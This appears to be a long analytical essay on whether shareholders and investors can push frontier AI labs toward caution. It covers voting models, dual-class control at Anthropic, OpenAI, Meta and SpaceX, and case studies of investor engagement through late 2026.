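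In November 2025, SEC staff announced that, for the season ending in September 2026, they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. A company could leave out a proposal if it told the SEC that it had a reasonable basis for doing so, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to go to court. In October, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had suggested that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals. If courts accepted that view, Delaware companies such as Anthropic could exclude almost all advisory proposals, which are the usual kind. In December, President Trump ordered the SEC to consider revising or withdrawing its rules on shareholder proposals, in an executive order aimed mainly at the firms that advise investors how to vote.

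A 2025 Texas law lets companies set much higher minimum holdings for shareholder proposals, and SpaceX, which is incorporated there, chose to do so. To submit a proposal, its shareholders must hold 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and ask holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power for support, according to the Council of Institutional Investors. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent would cost around $30 billion, which is more than an ordinary pension fund is likely to put into one company.

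### Why slightly caring shareholders might vote for caution

Shareholders would have little reason to fight over voting rights if they always voted for the highest profit. Broccardo and colleagues model why they might not. Each company can be clean or dirty. A dirty company does harm worth *h* to the outside world, which it can avoid by paying a fixed cost *c*. Society gains from the clean choice whenever *h* is greater than *c*. Each shareholder puts a weight λ on other people's welfare, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as their own.

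Suppose that a shareholder owns a fraction *s* of the company, and everyone votes for the outcome they want. Cleaning up costs this shareholder *s × c*. Everybody else gains the harm avoided, minus the part of the bill that falls on the other shareholders. The shareholder votes for the clean choice if:

λ × [h − (1 − s) × c] > s × c

For example, let the clean choice cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm.

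| Share of the company owned | Personal cost of the clean choice | Value a shareholder must put on a dollar to others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $10 million | More than 33 cents |
| 8 percent | $800,000 | More than 3.8 cents |
| 0.1 percent | $10,000 | More than 0.05 cents |

As *s* approaches zero, the personal cost disappears and the test becomes whether *h* is greater than *c*. Anyone who cares about others at all then votes for what is best for society. If such people hold most of the votes, the company becomes clean, and selfish shareholders have to pay their share of the cost too, as they would with a tax.

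Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic substance instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Other researchers had used court documents to estimate that burning it would have cost $19 million and avoided $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont, so it would have paid $3.8 million of the cost. A person with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have paid about 19 cents, using present-day market values. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision to pollute.

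The same people would vote the same way if every company held its vote at once. Their losses would be larger, but so would the harm they prevented. This holds only if each dollar lost matters equally to them. Someone who would lose a large part of their retirement savings may vote no, even though they would happily give up 19 cents.

Somebody also has to pay for the campaign. If putting the question to a vote costs $1 million and the net gain to society is $20 million, only people who value a dollar for others at more than 5 cents of their own money will contribute. That is 100 times the weight a holder of 0.1 percent of the shares must give to others' gains to vote yes. An influential investor with few votes could therefore still be useful by doing the expensive work of organising shareholders who care a little but would never start a campaign themselves.

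### Why leaving achieves less in the model, and when it achieves more

As in Heinkel and colleagues' model, leaving lowers the share price, and some managers clean up to win investors back. If 20 percent of investors refuse to hold dirty companies, prices fall by 20 percent of the clean-up cost, or $2 million per company in the example. The number of companies that clean up depends on how many investors leave and how readily the others buy:

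clean companies = μ × N − μ × (1 − μ) × k

Here *N* is the number of companies and μ is the fraction of investors who leave. The term *k* is higher when cleaning up is expensive and when other investors don't mind taking the extra risk. With 100 companies and a *k* of 50, 12 companies clean up if 20 percent of investors leave, and 48 clean up if 60 percent leave. All 100 clean up only if every investor leaves.

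Investors also have to care much more about the harm to leave than to vote. Those who leave give up the higher returns on dirty shares to the investors who replace them. In effect, the people who leave pay most of the cost of the clean-up they bring about. Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody leaves if even the most caring investors value the harm at less than three-quarters of the cost (λ × *h* < ¾ × *c*). With the same $10 million cost and $30 million harm, somebody must value others' dollars at 25 cents or more before anyone leaves, whereas a holder of 0.1 percent needed to value them at only a twentieth of a cent to vote for the clean choice.

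The result reverses when most investors are selfish. Suppose 80 percent care nothing for others and 20 percent value a dollar to someone else at 45 cents. If everyone stays, the selfish majority wins every vote and all 100 companies keep polluting. If the caring minority leaves, only 12 companies clean up, but exit still does better than voice.

Even this depends on the minority acting together. At 45 cents, each is willing to stay out if the other caring investors have left too, but none gains enough to leave first. One large investor's exit might then lead others to leave. The companies must also believe that the investors will stay away, but once a company has paid to clean up, the people who left are tempted to buy the more profitable dirty shares again. Leaving can also push companies into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents.

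Broccardo and colleagues accept that an exit campaign gets more attention than a vote because it makes news each time a well-known institution joins. This publicity might persuade people who did not care before, but their model leaves out that effect because it assumes fixed preferences.

### Who can outvote whom at the labs

The argument for voice depends on the majority's vote binding the company, but outside shareholders at the leading AI companies cannot win a binding vote on their own.

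| Company | Who has control | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The founders' company has 50.1 percent of general votes, and a trust elects most of the board | Decide a vote if the founders are deadlocked |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Persuade the foundation, or use contract rights |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes | Win if one of the two founders joins them |
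| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes | Advise |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk had 85.1 percent of the votes before its share offering | Advise |

At Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and selling more stock to the public cannot dilute that percentage. Holders of ordinary shares, including those sold at the listing, have the other 49.9 percent. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, as Lichtenberg reported. The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Existing trustees appoint new ones, so shareholders have no say in that either, according to Zinner.

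The trust is meant to keep the company to its public purpose, and a worried investor may prefer it to an ordinary shareholder majority. But as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence decisions to release models mainly through the directors they chose.

An investor who wants to win a general vote at Anthropic has to persuade most of the seven founders. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders, who therefore decide the result. The founders lose control after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at the company. The non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and the other suppliers that invested at the listing gain votes if an unconnected buyer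 acquires them. A sale by Amazon to such a buyer would therefore add new voters, but they would only share the same 49.9 percent of votes with the other ordinary shareholders.

OpenAI's foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors since a reorganisation in October 2025. A safety committee at the foundation can also stop a model's release. Microsoft and SoftBank have far more money at stake than most investors, but their shares don't let them replace the board. A shareholder who wants OpenAI to be more careful would probably achieve more by persuading the safety committee than by collecting other shareholders' votes.

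SpaceX belongs on the list because it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It sells the public shares with one vote each, while Musk holds most of a class with ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That class also elects 51 percent of the directors as long as any of its shares exist. At Meta, where Zuckerberg has similar control, proposals for one vote per share have repeatedly won most of the votes cast by outside shareholders, but his votes have defeated them.

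Arrangements like these have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. One reason, which Broccardo and colleagues foresaw, is that founders who expect shareholders to press for costly reforms can write a charter that stops them. The Council of Institutional Investors believes unequal votes damage a company's value in the long run and wants companies to end them within seven years of listing. But investors have had little reason to refuse the shares. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have slightly trailed.

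Founder control could also protect a careful lab from a takeover. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if dirty and $90 million if clean, and its shareholders have voted for clean. A buyer offers $95 million for the whole company and says anyone who refuses will get a lower price once the deal goes through. Even shareholders who want the company clean will sell, since a single refusal is very unlikely to stop the takeover. The buyer then makes the company dirty again and gains $5 million. Nobody could take over Anthropic in this way without the founders' agreement. But this protection depends on the founders' judgment, and outside shareholders cannot remove them if that judgment fails.

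### How well the other assumptions fit

Even with equal votes, a frontier lab would differ from the polluter in the model, because everyone in the model knows how much harm the polluter does. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much a particular delay would reduce the risk. Suppose a six-month delay costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the reduction is one in 1,000 should vote for the delay, and someone who thinks it is one in 100,000 should vote against it, even if they care equally about other people. Shareholders would vote mostly on their beliefs about the danger, and they know much less about the lab's models than its managers do.

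DuPont could have bought an incinerator to keep a chemical out of a river, but no lab can buy equipment that makes a frontier model safe. A lab can test for longer, restrict what a model may do or wait for better safety research. These steps may help, but none eliminates the danger. If shareholders simply propose that a lab be safe, the proposal is hard to enforce. They would do better to ask for something outsiders can check, such as an independent evaluation before each release, even if that covers only part of the risk.

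The model also includes only the cost to shareholders, because a clean company produces as much as a dirty one. But when a lab delays a useful AI model, its users lose benefits too, and perhaps so do patients waiting for a treatment. Broccardo and colleagues warn that shareholders who consider the harm but not the cost of preventing it will vote for too much caution. For AI, a fair count would have to include those lost benefits.

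There may also be no majority of shareholders who care, since most investors seem unmoved by the danger. Chip and cloud companies would lose sales as well as share value if the labs slowed down. Small shareholders are more like the voters in the model, but most of them own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Some managers have begun to ask clients for their views or let them choose how to vote, and BlackRock gives some clients that choice. Clients would still have to weigh their savings against the danger. Because index funds hold so much in AI companies, a vote to slow the whole industry could cost their clients much more than one company's incinerator would.

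The model's most important assumption may be that one company's clean-up does not lead another to pollute more. But if a lab delays an AI model, its customers can move to a competitor, which then has more money to build its own. In the earlier example, the clean choice costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm. If rivals replace 70 percent of that harm, the benefit falls to $9 million, which is less than the cost. The clean choice is worthwhile only if they replace less than two-thirds.

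Shareholders with stakes in several competing labs have an advantage because they could ask all of them to accept the same limit. They would lose less than investors in a single lab if customers moved from one lab to another, and each lab would have less reason to fear falling behind. Founders and the OpenAI Foundation could still refuse, and developers that these shareholders can't influence could continue without the limit.

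### What engagement has achieved at ordinary companies

Shareholders sometimes get what they ask for in private. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examines one large asset manager's records of 2,152 attempts between 1999 and 2009 to change 613 listed American companies' conduct on environmental, social or governance matters. About 18 percent succeeded, after around a year and a half on average. An attempt counted as a success when the manager recorded that the company had done what it asked. This measure is fairly generous, since a company could satisfy some requests by publishing information or adopting a policy.

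In the year after the first contact, the share prices of companies that agreed rose about 7 percent more than expected, with no such rise when the attempt failed. Successful engagement may have made companies more valuable, but the asset manager chose its targets, and well-run companies may have been more willing to agree. The finding is also weak evidence about requests that cost shareholders money. A request that a frontier lab give up months of sales would be much more expensive than most of those in the study.

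A later study, *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2021) by Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma, examined companies that New York City's pension funds had targeted with shareholder proposals. According to Broccardo and colleagues, it found that the targeted companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, mainly by preventing pollution. This is better evidence than a promise or a new policy, because the researchers used data from individual plants. However, the companies could reduce pollution with existing equipment, and regulators already collected data on their releases.

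Evidence on the largest fund managers is less direct. José Azar and colleagues found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions around the World* (2021) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their talks with companies about climate on large polluters in which they owned substantial stakes. Companies in which the three held larger stakes later emitted less. The three might have caused this, or they might have invested more in companies that were going to cut emissions anyway.

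At most of these companies, an asset manager whose private requests failed could join other shareholders in voting against the directors. Zuckerberg and Musk do not face that threat, so the success rates at ordinary companies probably overstate what the same requests would achieve at a founder-controlled lab. But Dimson and colleagues also found that companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to agree, and that investors did better on environmental and social requests when they worked together. Neither factor depends on investors being able to outvote the founders.

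## What investors have tried at AI labs, and what came of it

Backers who worry about AI have been trying to influence frontier labs since the early 2010s. Some took early stakes and got to know the founders, and one gave a grant that came with a board seat. In 2026, public pension officials wrote open letters to companies that were about to go public. A lab that does what an investor wanted may have planned to do it anyway, so timing alone doesn't show that the investor caused the change.

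### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the research the money would pay for. It wanted a say in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he had one vote. The announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and shared a house with Amodei. These ties probably helped Karnofsky get a hearing, which makes it hard to tell how much influence the grant itself added.

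OpenAI's record during Karnofsky's four years on the board is mixed. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's whole grant. Karnofsky may have achieved a good deal in private, but the board did not publish its discussions, and no public evidence ties a particular decision to him. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he strengthened the charter or tried to limit OpenAI's move into business.

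He also had little leverage after the three-year grant ended, because Open Philanthropy had no shares to vote or sell. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. She did not represent her former employer, though she shared many of its concerns. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in the decision. Toner, the board's last obvious link to the 2017 grant, left when Altman returned.

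### Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI

OpenAI had already lost a more famous backer, Elon Musk, by then. He helped found it in 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and gave it a little under $45 million by OpenAI's account. By 2017 he and the other founders agreed it needed far more money, but the others would not give him control. He left the board in February 2018, and the much larger donations OpenAI had hoped for never came.

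Musk's exit from OpenAI is the closest example of a frontier lab being affected by the loss of a backer's money. OpenAI turned to commercial investors, and Microsoft's first billion dollars arrived the following year. OpenAI would probably have needed commercial money eventually, since donors were unlikely to pay for the amount of computing it wanted. But Musk's exit seems to have hastened the change, which he later went to court to oppose. He had also wanted to run the organisation himself, so his departure is weak evidence of what would happen if a backer left purely over safety.

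### Jaan Tallinn at DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn has probably done more than any other private investor to combine stakes in frontier labs with work to reduce the dangers of AI. He became worried about those dangers after reading the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, whom he met in 2009. His investment fund later joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. An investor with 1 percent can urge the founders to keep safety in mind but cannot block their decisions.

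Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended Tallinn's stake and any standing it gave him. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never publicly named its members. No public evidence links Tallinn to the promise, and the founders had their own reasons to want it.

In a Manifold podcast interview recorded in late April 2026, Tallinn described what he understood to be the plan of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead over everyone else, stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas moved between the companies and nobody could get far ahead. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round, so by his own account one lab he backed helped undo the safety plan of another. He already had doubts about this in 2023, when he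 told Semafor that it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but that another lab also meant proliferation.

Tallinn could have had a vote on Anthropic's board, but he told Manifold that he chose not to take a seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that he co-founded. A director owes duties to the company, and the institute wanted to be free to criticise it. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No lab complied. Tallinn said that the institute had specified a length for the pause partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention, so the letter may still have achieved some of what the institute wanted.

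The interview also contains the best evidence on how much Tallinn can do from inside. Earlier that month, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't restrain themselves. The host, the physicist Steve Hsu, thought Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat on Anthropic's board and a stake of perhaps $10 billion, though he warned that the dollar figure came from an AI system and could be totally wrong. Hsu asked whether Tallinn had played a role in the delay.

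Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He said individual stakeholders had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and events moved so fast that they were hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. Asked later about being both an investor and a campaigner, he said he couldn't make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do.

An investor has an incentive to claim credit for a decision like the Mythos delay, so Tallinn's denial is fairly convincing. He may still have had a less visible effect. Without his money in 2021, Anthropic might have started with less cautious backers, or later, or on a smaller scale. Nobody can say which, and Tallinn himself seems unsure whether such efforts do good overall. He told Manifold that people working on AI safety can be much more certain that they will have an impact than that it will be positive, since many of their techniques have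 also helped labs build more capable models.

He now spends much of his effort outside the companies, although he knows the heads of the leading labs and says he gets on well with them. For several years he and the Future of Life Institute tried to persuade legislators, but he said they had made little progress with the current US administration. He has since turned to building public demand for rules.

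### Investors who pressed the other way

Investors can also push a lab to be less cautious. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but heavy pressure from investors and a revolt by employees brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Nearly all of the staff had threatened to quit, so the investors might not have succeeded alone.

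Anthropic's investors faced a similar choice in early 2026 and disagreed about it. The company would not let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The disputed contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but the label threatened much more because, on a broad reading, any company that did business with the department would have to stop using Anthropic's products. The State and Treasury departments also said they would stop using them.

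*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) draws on interviews with six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap said he disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the restrictions but thought the company had to be realistic, because America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer limits. He was also disappointed that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing in public.

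Others backed the company. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay supporting Amodei and arguing that no one could accept an AI error that killed the wrong person. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic on balance, since it had lost contracts but won millions of supporters. He said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help the company. Anthropic's app became the most downloaded on both Apple and Android phones in the days after the department made a deal with OpenAI instead, which gave his commercial forecast some support.

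None of these investors could decide the matter. Some held shares through vehicles that pool many people's money to buy a single stake, and one had recently sold. Mathews counted about 270 smaller investors and expected the views of the largest to matter more. Amazon was among the largest, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Jassy also met Amodei. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a way out of the dispute.

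When Mathews published her article on March 5, Anthropic was keeping its restrictions and people expected it to challenge the label in court. If the worried investors had asked it to give way, they had not yet succeeded. Its founders were in a position to disappoint some shareholders, especially since others supported them. Many early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Anthropic also had many investors in Europe, where people are less sympathetic to the Pentagon. A lab that chooses its early investors partly for their values may find it easier to resist pressure later. But Anthropic's restrictions cost it little revenue directly and won it customers. Investors might have been more united against caution if it had meant holding back the company's best-selling model for a year.

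### What analysts and investors ask about

Professional investors rarely bring up catastrophe when they discuss AI companies. Naveen Sarma, the S&P analyst whom Peck interviewed, said people in his meetings didn't necessarily ask whether a company might end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

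Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was more concerned, but he told Peck that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that would cost investors money. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update in 2024 crashed computers around the world and wiped out a large part of the company's market value.

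Peck spoke to only a few people, but Malek's answer suggests how a worried investor could find allies. Someone like Malek would at most listen politely to a shareholder who asked a lab to prevent the end of humanity. A request for better protection against rogue AI agents or model theft would address some of the same risks, and would concern losses that other shareholders might expect to suffer. But a lab could satisfy those shareholders with good security and insurance while still building systems that nobody knows how to control.

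By November, researchers and investors were warning about Anthropic's environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported these warnings the day before the shares began trading.

### Votes on AI at large technology companies

Shareholder votes give a broader picture than interviews because every shareholder can vote. Campaigners have put several proposals about AI to the large listed companies that build frontier models or fund the labs that do. For example, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their AI tools would create or spread false information.

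| Company | Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21 percent |
| Amazon | May 2024 | New board committee on AI | About 10 percent |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17 percent |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18 percent |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36 percent |

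All five proposals failed. The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among other shareholders because the founders hold so many of the votes. If Mark Zuckerberg cast 60 percent of Meta's votes against the proposal, the 17 percent in favour was a little over two-fifths of the remaining votes. The same calculation for Alphabet, whose founders have about 51 percent of the votes, gives more than a third. At Amazon and Microsoft every share has one vote, so ordinary shareholders there did reject the proposals by wide margins.

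These were modest requests. Four were for a report, one was for a committee, and none would have delayed a model. The most popular was about where Microsoft got its training data, a subject on which companies face expensive lawsuits. That fits Malek's remark that he prefers to worry about losses he can picture. Unless opinion has changed a lot since 2024, a proposal to slow down frontier AI would probably get less support than any of these did.

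The votes may still have helped the campaigners who called them. Under SEC rules, a proposal can generally return within a few years if it won 5 percent support the first time, 15 percent the second and 25 percent after that, so campaigners could try again. Companies also sometimes agree to part of a request to avoid a second vote. But a company that later publishes a report on AI risks could equally be responding to new laws, customers or its own lawyers.

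### Pension funds and the SpaceX listing

The three pension leaders who wrote to SpaceX in May 2026 asked for ordinary shareholder protections and did not ask for changes to how the company developed AI. Besides their requests on voting rights, the chair and arbitration, they asked for a board with an independent majority and independent approval of SpaceX's dealings with Musk's other companies, according to the Miami Herald's *New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure*. They also asked SpaceX to remove the terms that let Musk block his own dismissal and to meet with them.

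SpaceX made no concessions, and its representatives did not answer Reuters' questions about the letter. The officials were in a weak bargaining position because their funds copy major share indexes with part of their money and would have to buy SpaceX once the indexes included it. They acknowledged this in the letter, calling the company "an unavoidable holding in our portfolios". This gave them a good reason to care about its governance, but by saying so they also let Musk know that they would buy the shares whatever he did.

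Some Danish pension funds had more freedom and turned down SpaceX shares. Two days before the shares began trading, Rahbek (2026) reported in *Flere pensionsselskaber takker nej til Space X-aktie* that several funds would not buy them, including PFA, PBU and AkademikerPension, a fund for graduates that has often excluded companies on ethical grounds. On the day of the listing, Velliv barred SpaceX from its investments altogether. Its head of sustainable investment, Ulla Bendiktson, said in B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026) that Velliv disliked the combination of the valuation and the way the shares were coming to market, and was troubled that shareholders would have so little influence.

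These funds refused partly because they thought SpaceX was a poor investment, so their decision does not show that a pension fund will give up expected profit because of the dangers of AI. Their refusal also had no visible effect on the sale. SpaceX offered more than 555 million shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total. A $500 million order from a Danish fund would have been less than 1 percent of that.

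Judgments by index and ratings firms reach many more investors. Shortly before SpaceX's listing, MSCI gave the company its lowest ESG rating, CCC, which it had also given the Russian state after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026, *SpaceX får lavest mulige esg-score*). The listing still went ahead and was the largest share listing in history at the time.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compiles the S&P 500, made a decision with more direct consequences for SpaceX's shares. It kept its rules that a company must be profitable, have enough shares in public hands and have been listed for 12 months before it can join the index. Colliander (2026), in *S&P stänger dörren*, noted that this would delay billions in purchases by funds that copy the index. S&P was not judging SpaceX's conduct, but the decision suggests that pension funds which cannot avoid an index might achieve more by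 pressing the firm that writes its rules than by writing to Musk. An index compiler could require equal votes per share, and every company that wanted the index funds' money would have to consider it.

### Mark Levine's request to Anthropic

Mark Levine had planned since early in the year to use New York City's pension money in this way. In February he told an interviewer that he would work with state treasurers to press American companies, and he asked the AI and data company Palantir to hold an independent inquiry into human rights, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026).

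Levine's letter to Amodei, dated October 14, went further. It asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had fully and openly dealt with the concerns it had itself raised about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to 华尔街见闻's summary. His argument was financial as well as moral. He warned that the share price could fall sharply if a catastrophic safety failure happened after the listing, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

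The city's funds had about $330 billion in assets, but their holding in Anthropic was too small for Levine to block the listing. He still had good reason to act before it happened. Anthropic's shares would enter several indexes, including the Russell 3000, which the city's funds track, and the funds would then become long-term owners automatically, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). October was therefore one of his last chances to object before the funds bought most of the shares they would eventually own. But like the officials who wrote to SpaceX, he could not credibly say that the city would refuse to buy.

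By October 16, Anthropic had responded by opening a line of communication with Levine, according to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The article reported no result from the talks yet. SpaceX had not publicly shown the pension leaders any such interest. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it has more to lose than SpaceX does by ignoring a letter about it.

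On October 15, the day after the date on Levine's letter, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access that employees have. METR would almost certainly have got this access without Levine, though his letter may have affected the timing or the publicity. Anthropic could hardly have negotiated such an arrangement in a day, and 金融界 describes it as the first step in carrying out an earlier commitment. Amodei had proposed in September that leading labs bring in outside auditors, and Altman and Musk had both supported him.

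Levine repeated his warnings at the start of November and again asked Anthropic to deal with safety and governance first. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus said the company might slow or stop development if it concluded that the risks went beyond its safeguards. This disclosure could matter if a shareholder sued over a costly delay, since buyers had been told one was possible. But it left the decision with Anthropic and set no test that an outsider could check.

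It is also unclear how much a pause would have improved safety. Levine asked for a delay to the share sale, but Anthropic already had well over $100 billion and could have kept training models in the meantime. A delay would have helped only if Anthropic wanted the listing enough to offer something in return, such as binding terms for outside evaluations. Levine's letter didn't name those terms, which made it harder to judge afterwards because almost any new safety measure could have counted as a response.

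### Letters to the bank and the buyers

The SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds sponsored by American trade unions, tried to influence Anthropic indirectly. It first urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks arranging the company's listing, to postpone it. Then, on November 10, it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. These were sensible targets for a group with no vote at Anthropic, since a listing needs banks and buyers. But Morgan Stanley stood to earn fees from the listing, and there were plenty of other buyers.

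Other public investors, including officials from five states, also pressed AI companies during 2026. In October, investors with more than $11 trillion in assets signed a joint statement. That figure counts everything the signatories manage, most of it in companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI and much of it for clients who were not asked. Signing a statement also commits an investor to much less than promising to refuse new shares in a lab until it meets a stated condition. If every signatory had made that promise, the lab would have had to take notice.

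Anthropic listed on November 19 without having paused, and its founders kept their voting control. The company had added some text on AI safety to its registration statement and had begun giving METR access, but there is no public evidence that it did either because an investor asked. Demand for the shares stayed strong, so the warnings don't seem to have deterred many buyers.

### How much a handful of cases can show

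No investor in these cases clearly made a frontier lab more cautious. That is discouraging, but there are too few cases to rule out a fair chance of success. Dimson and colleagues found that requests to ordinary companies succeeded about 18 percent of the time. If investors had the same chance at AI labs and made seven independent attempts, the probability that all seven would fail is about 25 percent (0.82⁷). Even if each attempt had a 35 percent chance, all seven would fail about one time in 20. The real attempts overlapped, since Levine and the SOC Investment Group were both trying to delay the same listing, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent attempts would be.

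The cases that became public are probably not typical either. Investors on good terms with a lab's founders have little reason to publish a letter, and founders who take private advice seldom say who gave it. Amazon and Google may have persuaded Anthropic to drop a reckless plan, or to adopt one, without outsiders knowing. Open letters come disproportionately from investors with little other power, such as Levine, so public pressure looks less effective than it might be if a large shareholder tried it.

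Successes are just as hard to interpret. Tallinn backed Anthropic because its founders already cared about safety, so it would probably have taken some of the precautions he wanted even if he had never spoken to them. Separating his influence from theirs would require comparing Anthropic with a similar lab that had no such investor, and there isn't one. Investors could make future cases more informative with little effort by writing down, before they approach a lab, what they are asking for, by when, and how likely they think the lab is to do it anyway, then publishing the record a year or two later.

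## Whether respected investors make a risky lab look safer and speed the race

Critics of engagement argue that an investor who fails to make a lab more careful can still do harm, even though others would probably have supplied the money anyway. They have three reasons, which people often confuse. A respected backer may reassure investors, recruits and officials who would otherwise be warier of the lab. The backing may help create or enlarge a competitor, which makes rivals hurry. And someone with a fortune in a lab's shares may criticise it less.

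### Whether a backer's name reassures other people

Most people cannot judge for themselves how safe a frontier lab is, so they look at who supports it. If someone known for worrying about AI invests, others may assume that a well-informed person has already checked the lab. An engineer with the same worry may then take a job there, another investor may ask fewer questions, and an official may decide the company needs less supervision.

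To test this, a researcher could compare two similar labs, only one of which had such a backer, or compare what recruits and officials thought of a lab before and after the backer arrived. Nobody has published either kind of study. The nearest research concerns ordinary start-ups. David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) studied start-ups that had received several competing offers. They were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture firm with a high reputation, and they sold it shares at a discount of 10 to 14 percent. The founders evidently thought the firm's reputation was worth the lower share price. But a venture firm's reputation suggests that a company will make money, and a reputation for caution may not work in the same way.

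Other investors probably need little reassurance about safety, because analysts report that most of them don't ask about it. Anthropic also kept raising money after its largest early backer, FTX, collapsed in disgrace. Within about six months, it had raised money from Google and a further $450 million in a round led by the venture firm Spark Capital. But ChatGPT had made investors eager for AI companies in the meantime, so this is only rough evidence of how much a backer's reputation matters.

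The effect on recruits is more plausible. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). For years, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, advertised jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI to people who wanted to do good. Hiring such people benefits a lab, and money alone doesn't easily attract them. But these recruits may have come because of the founders, whom many of them knew, rather than the investors. There is no public evidence that any official went easier on a lab because of its backers.

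### The MisAnthropic Statement

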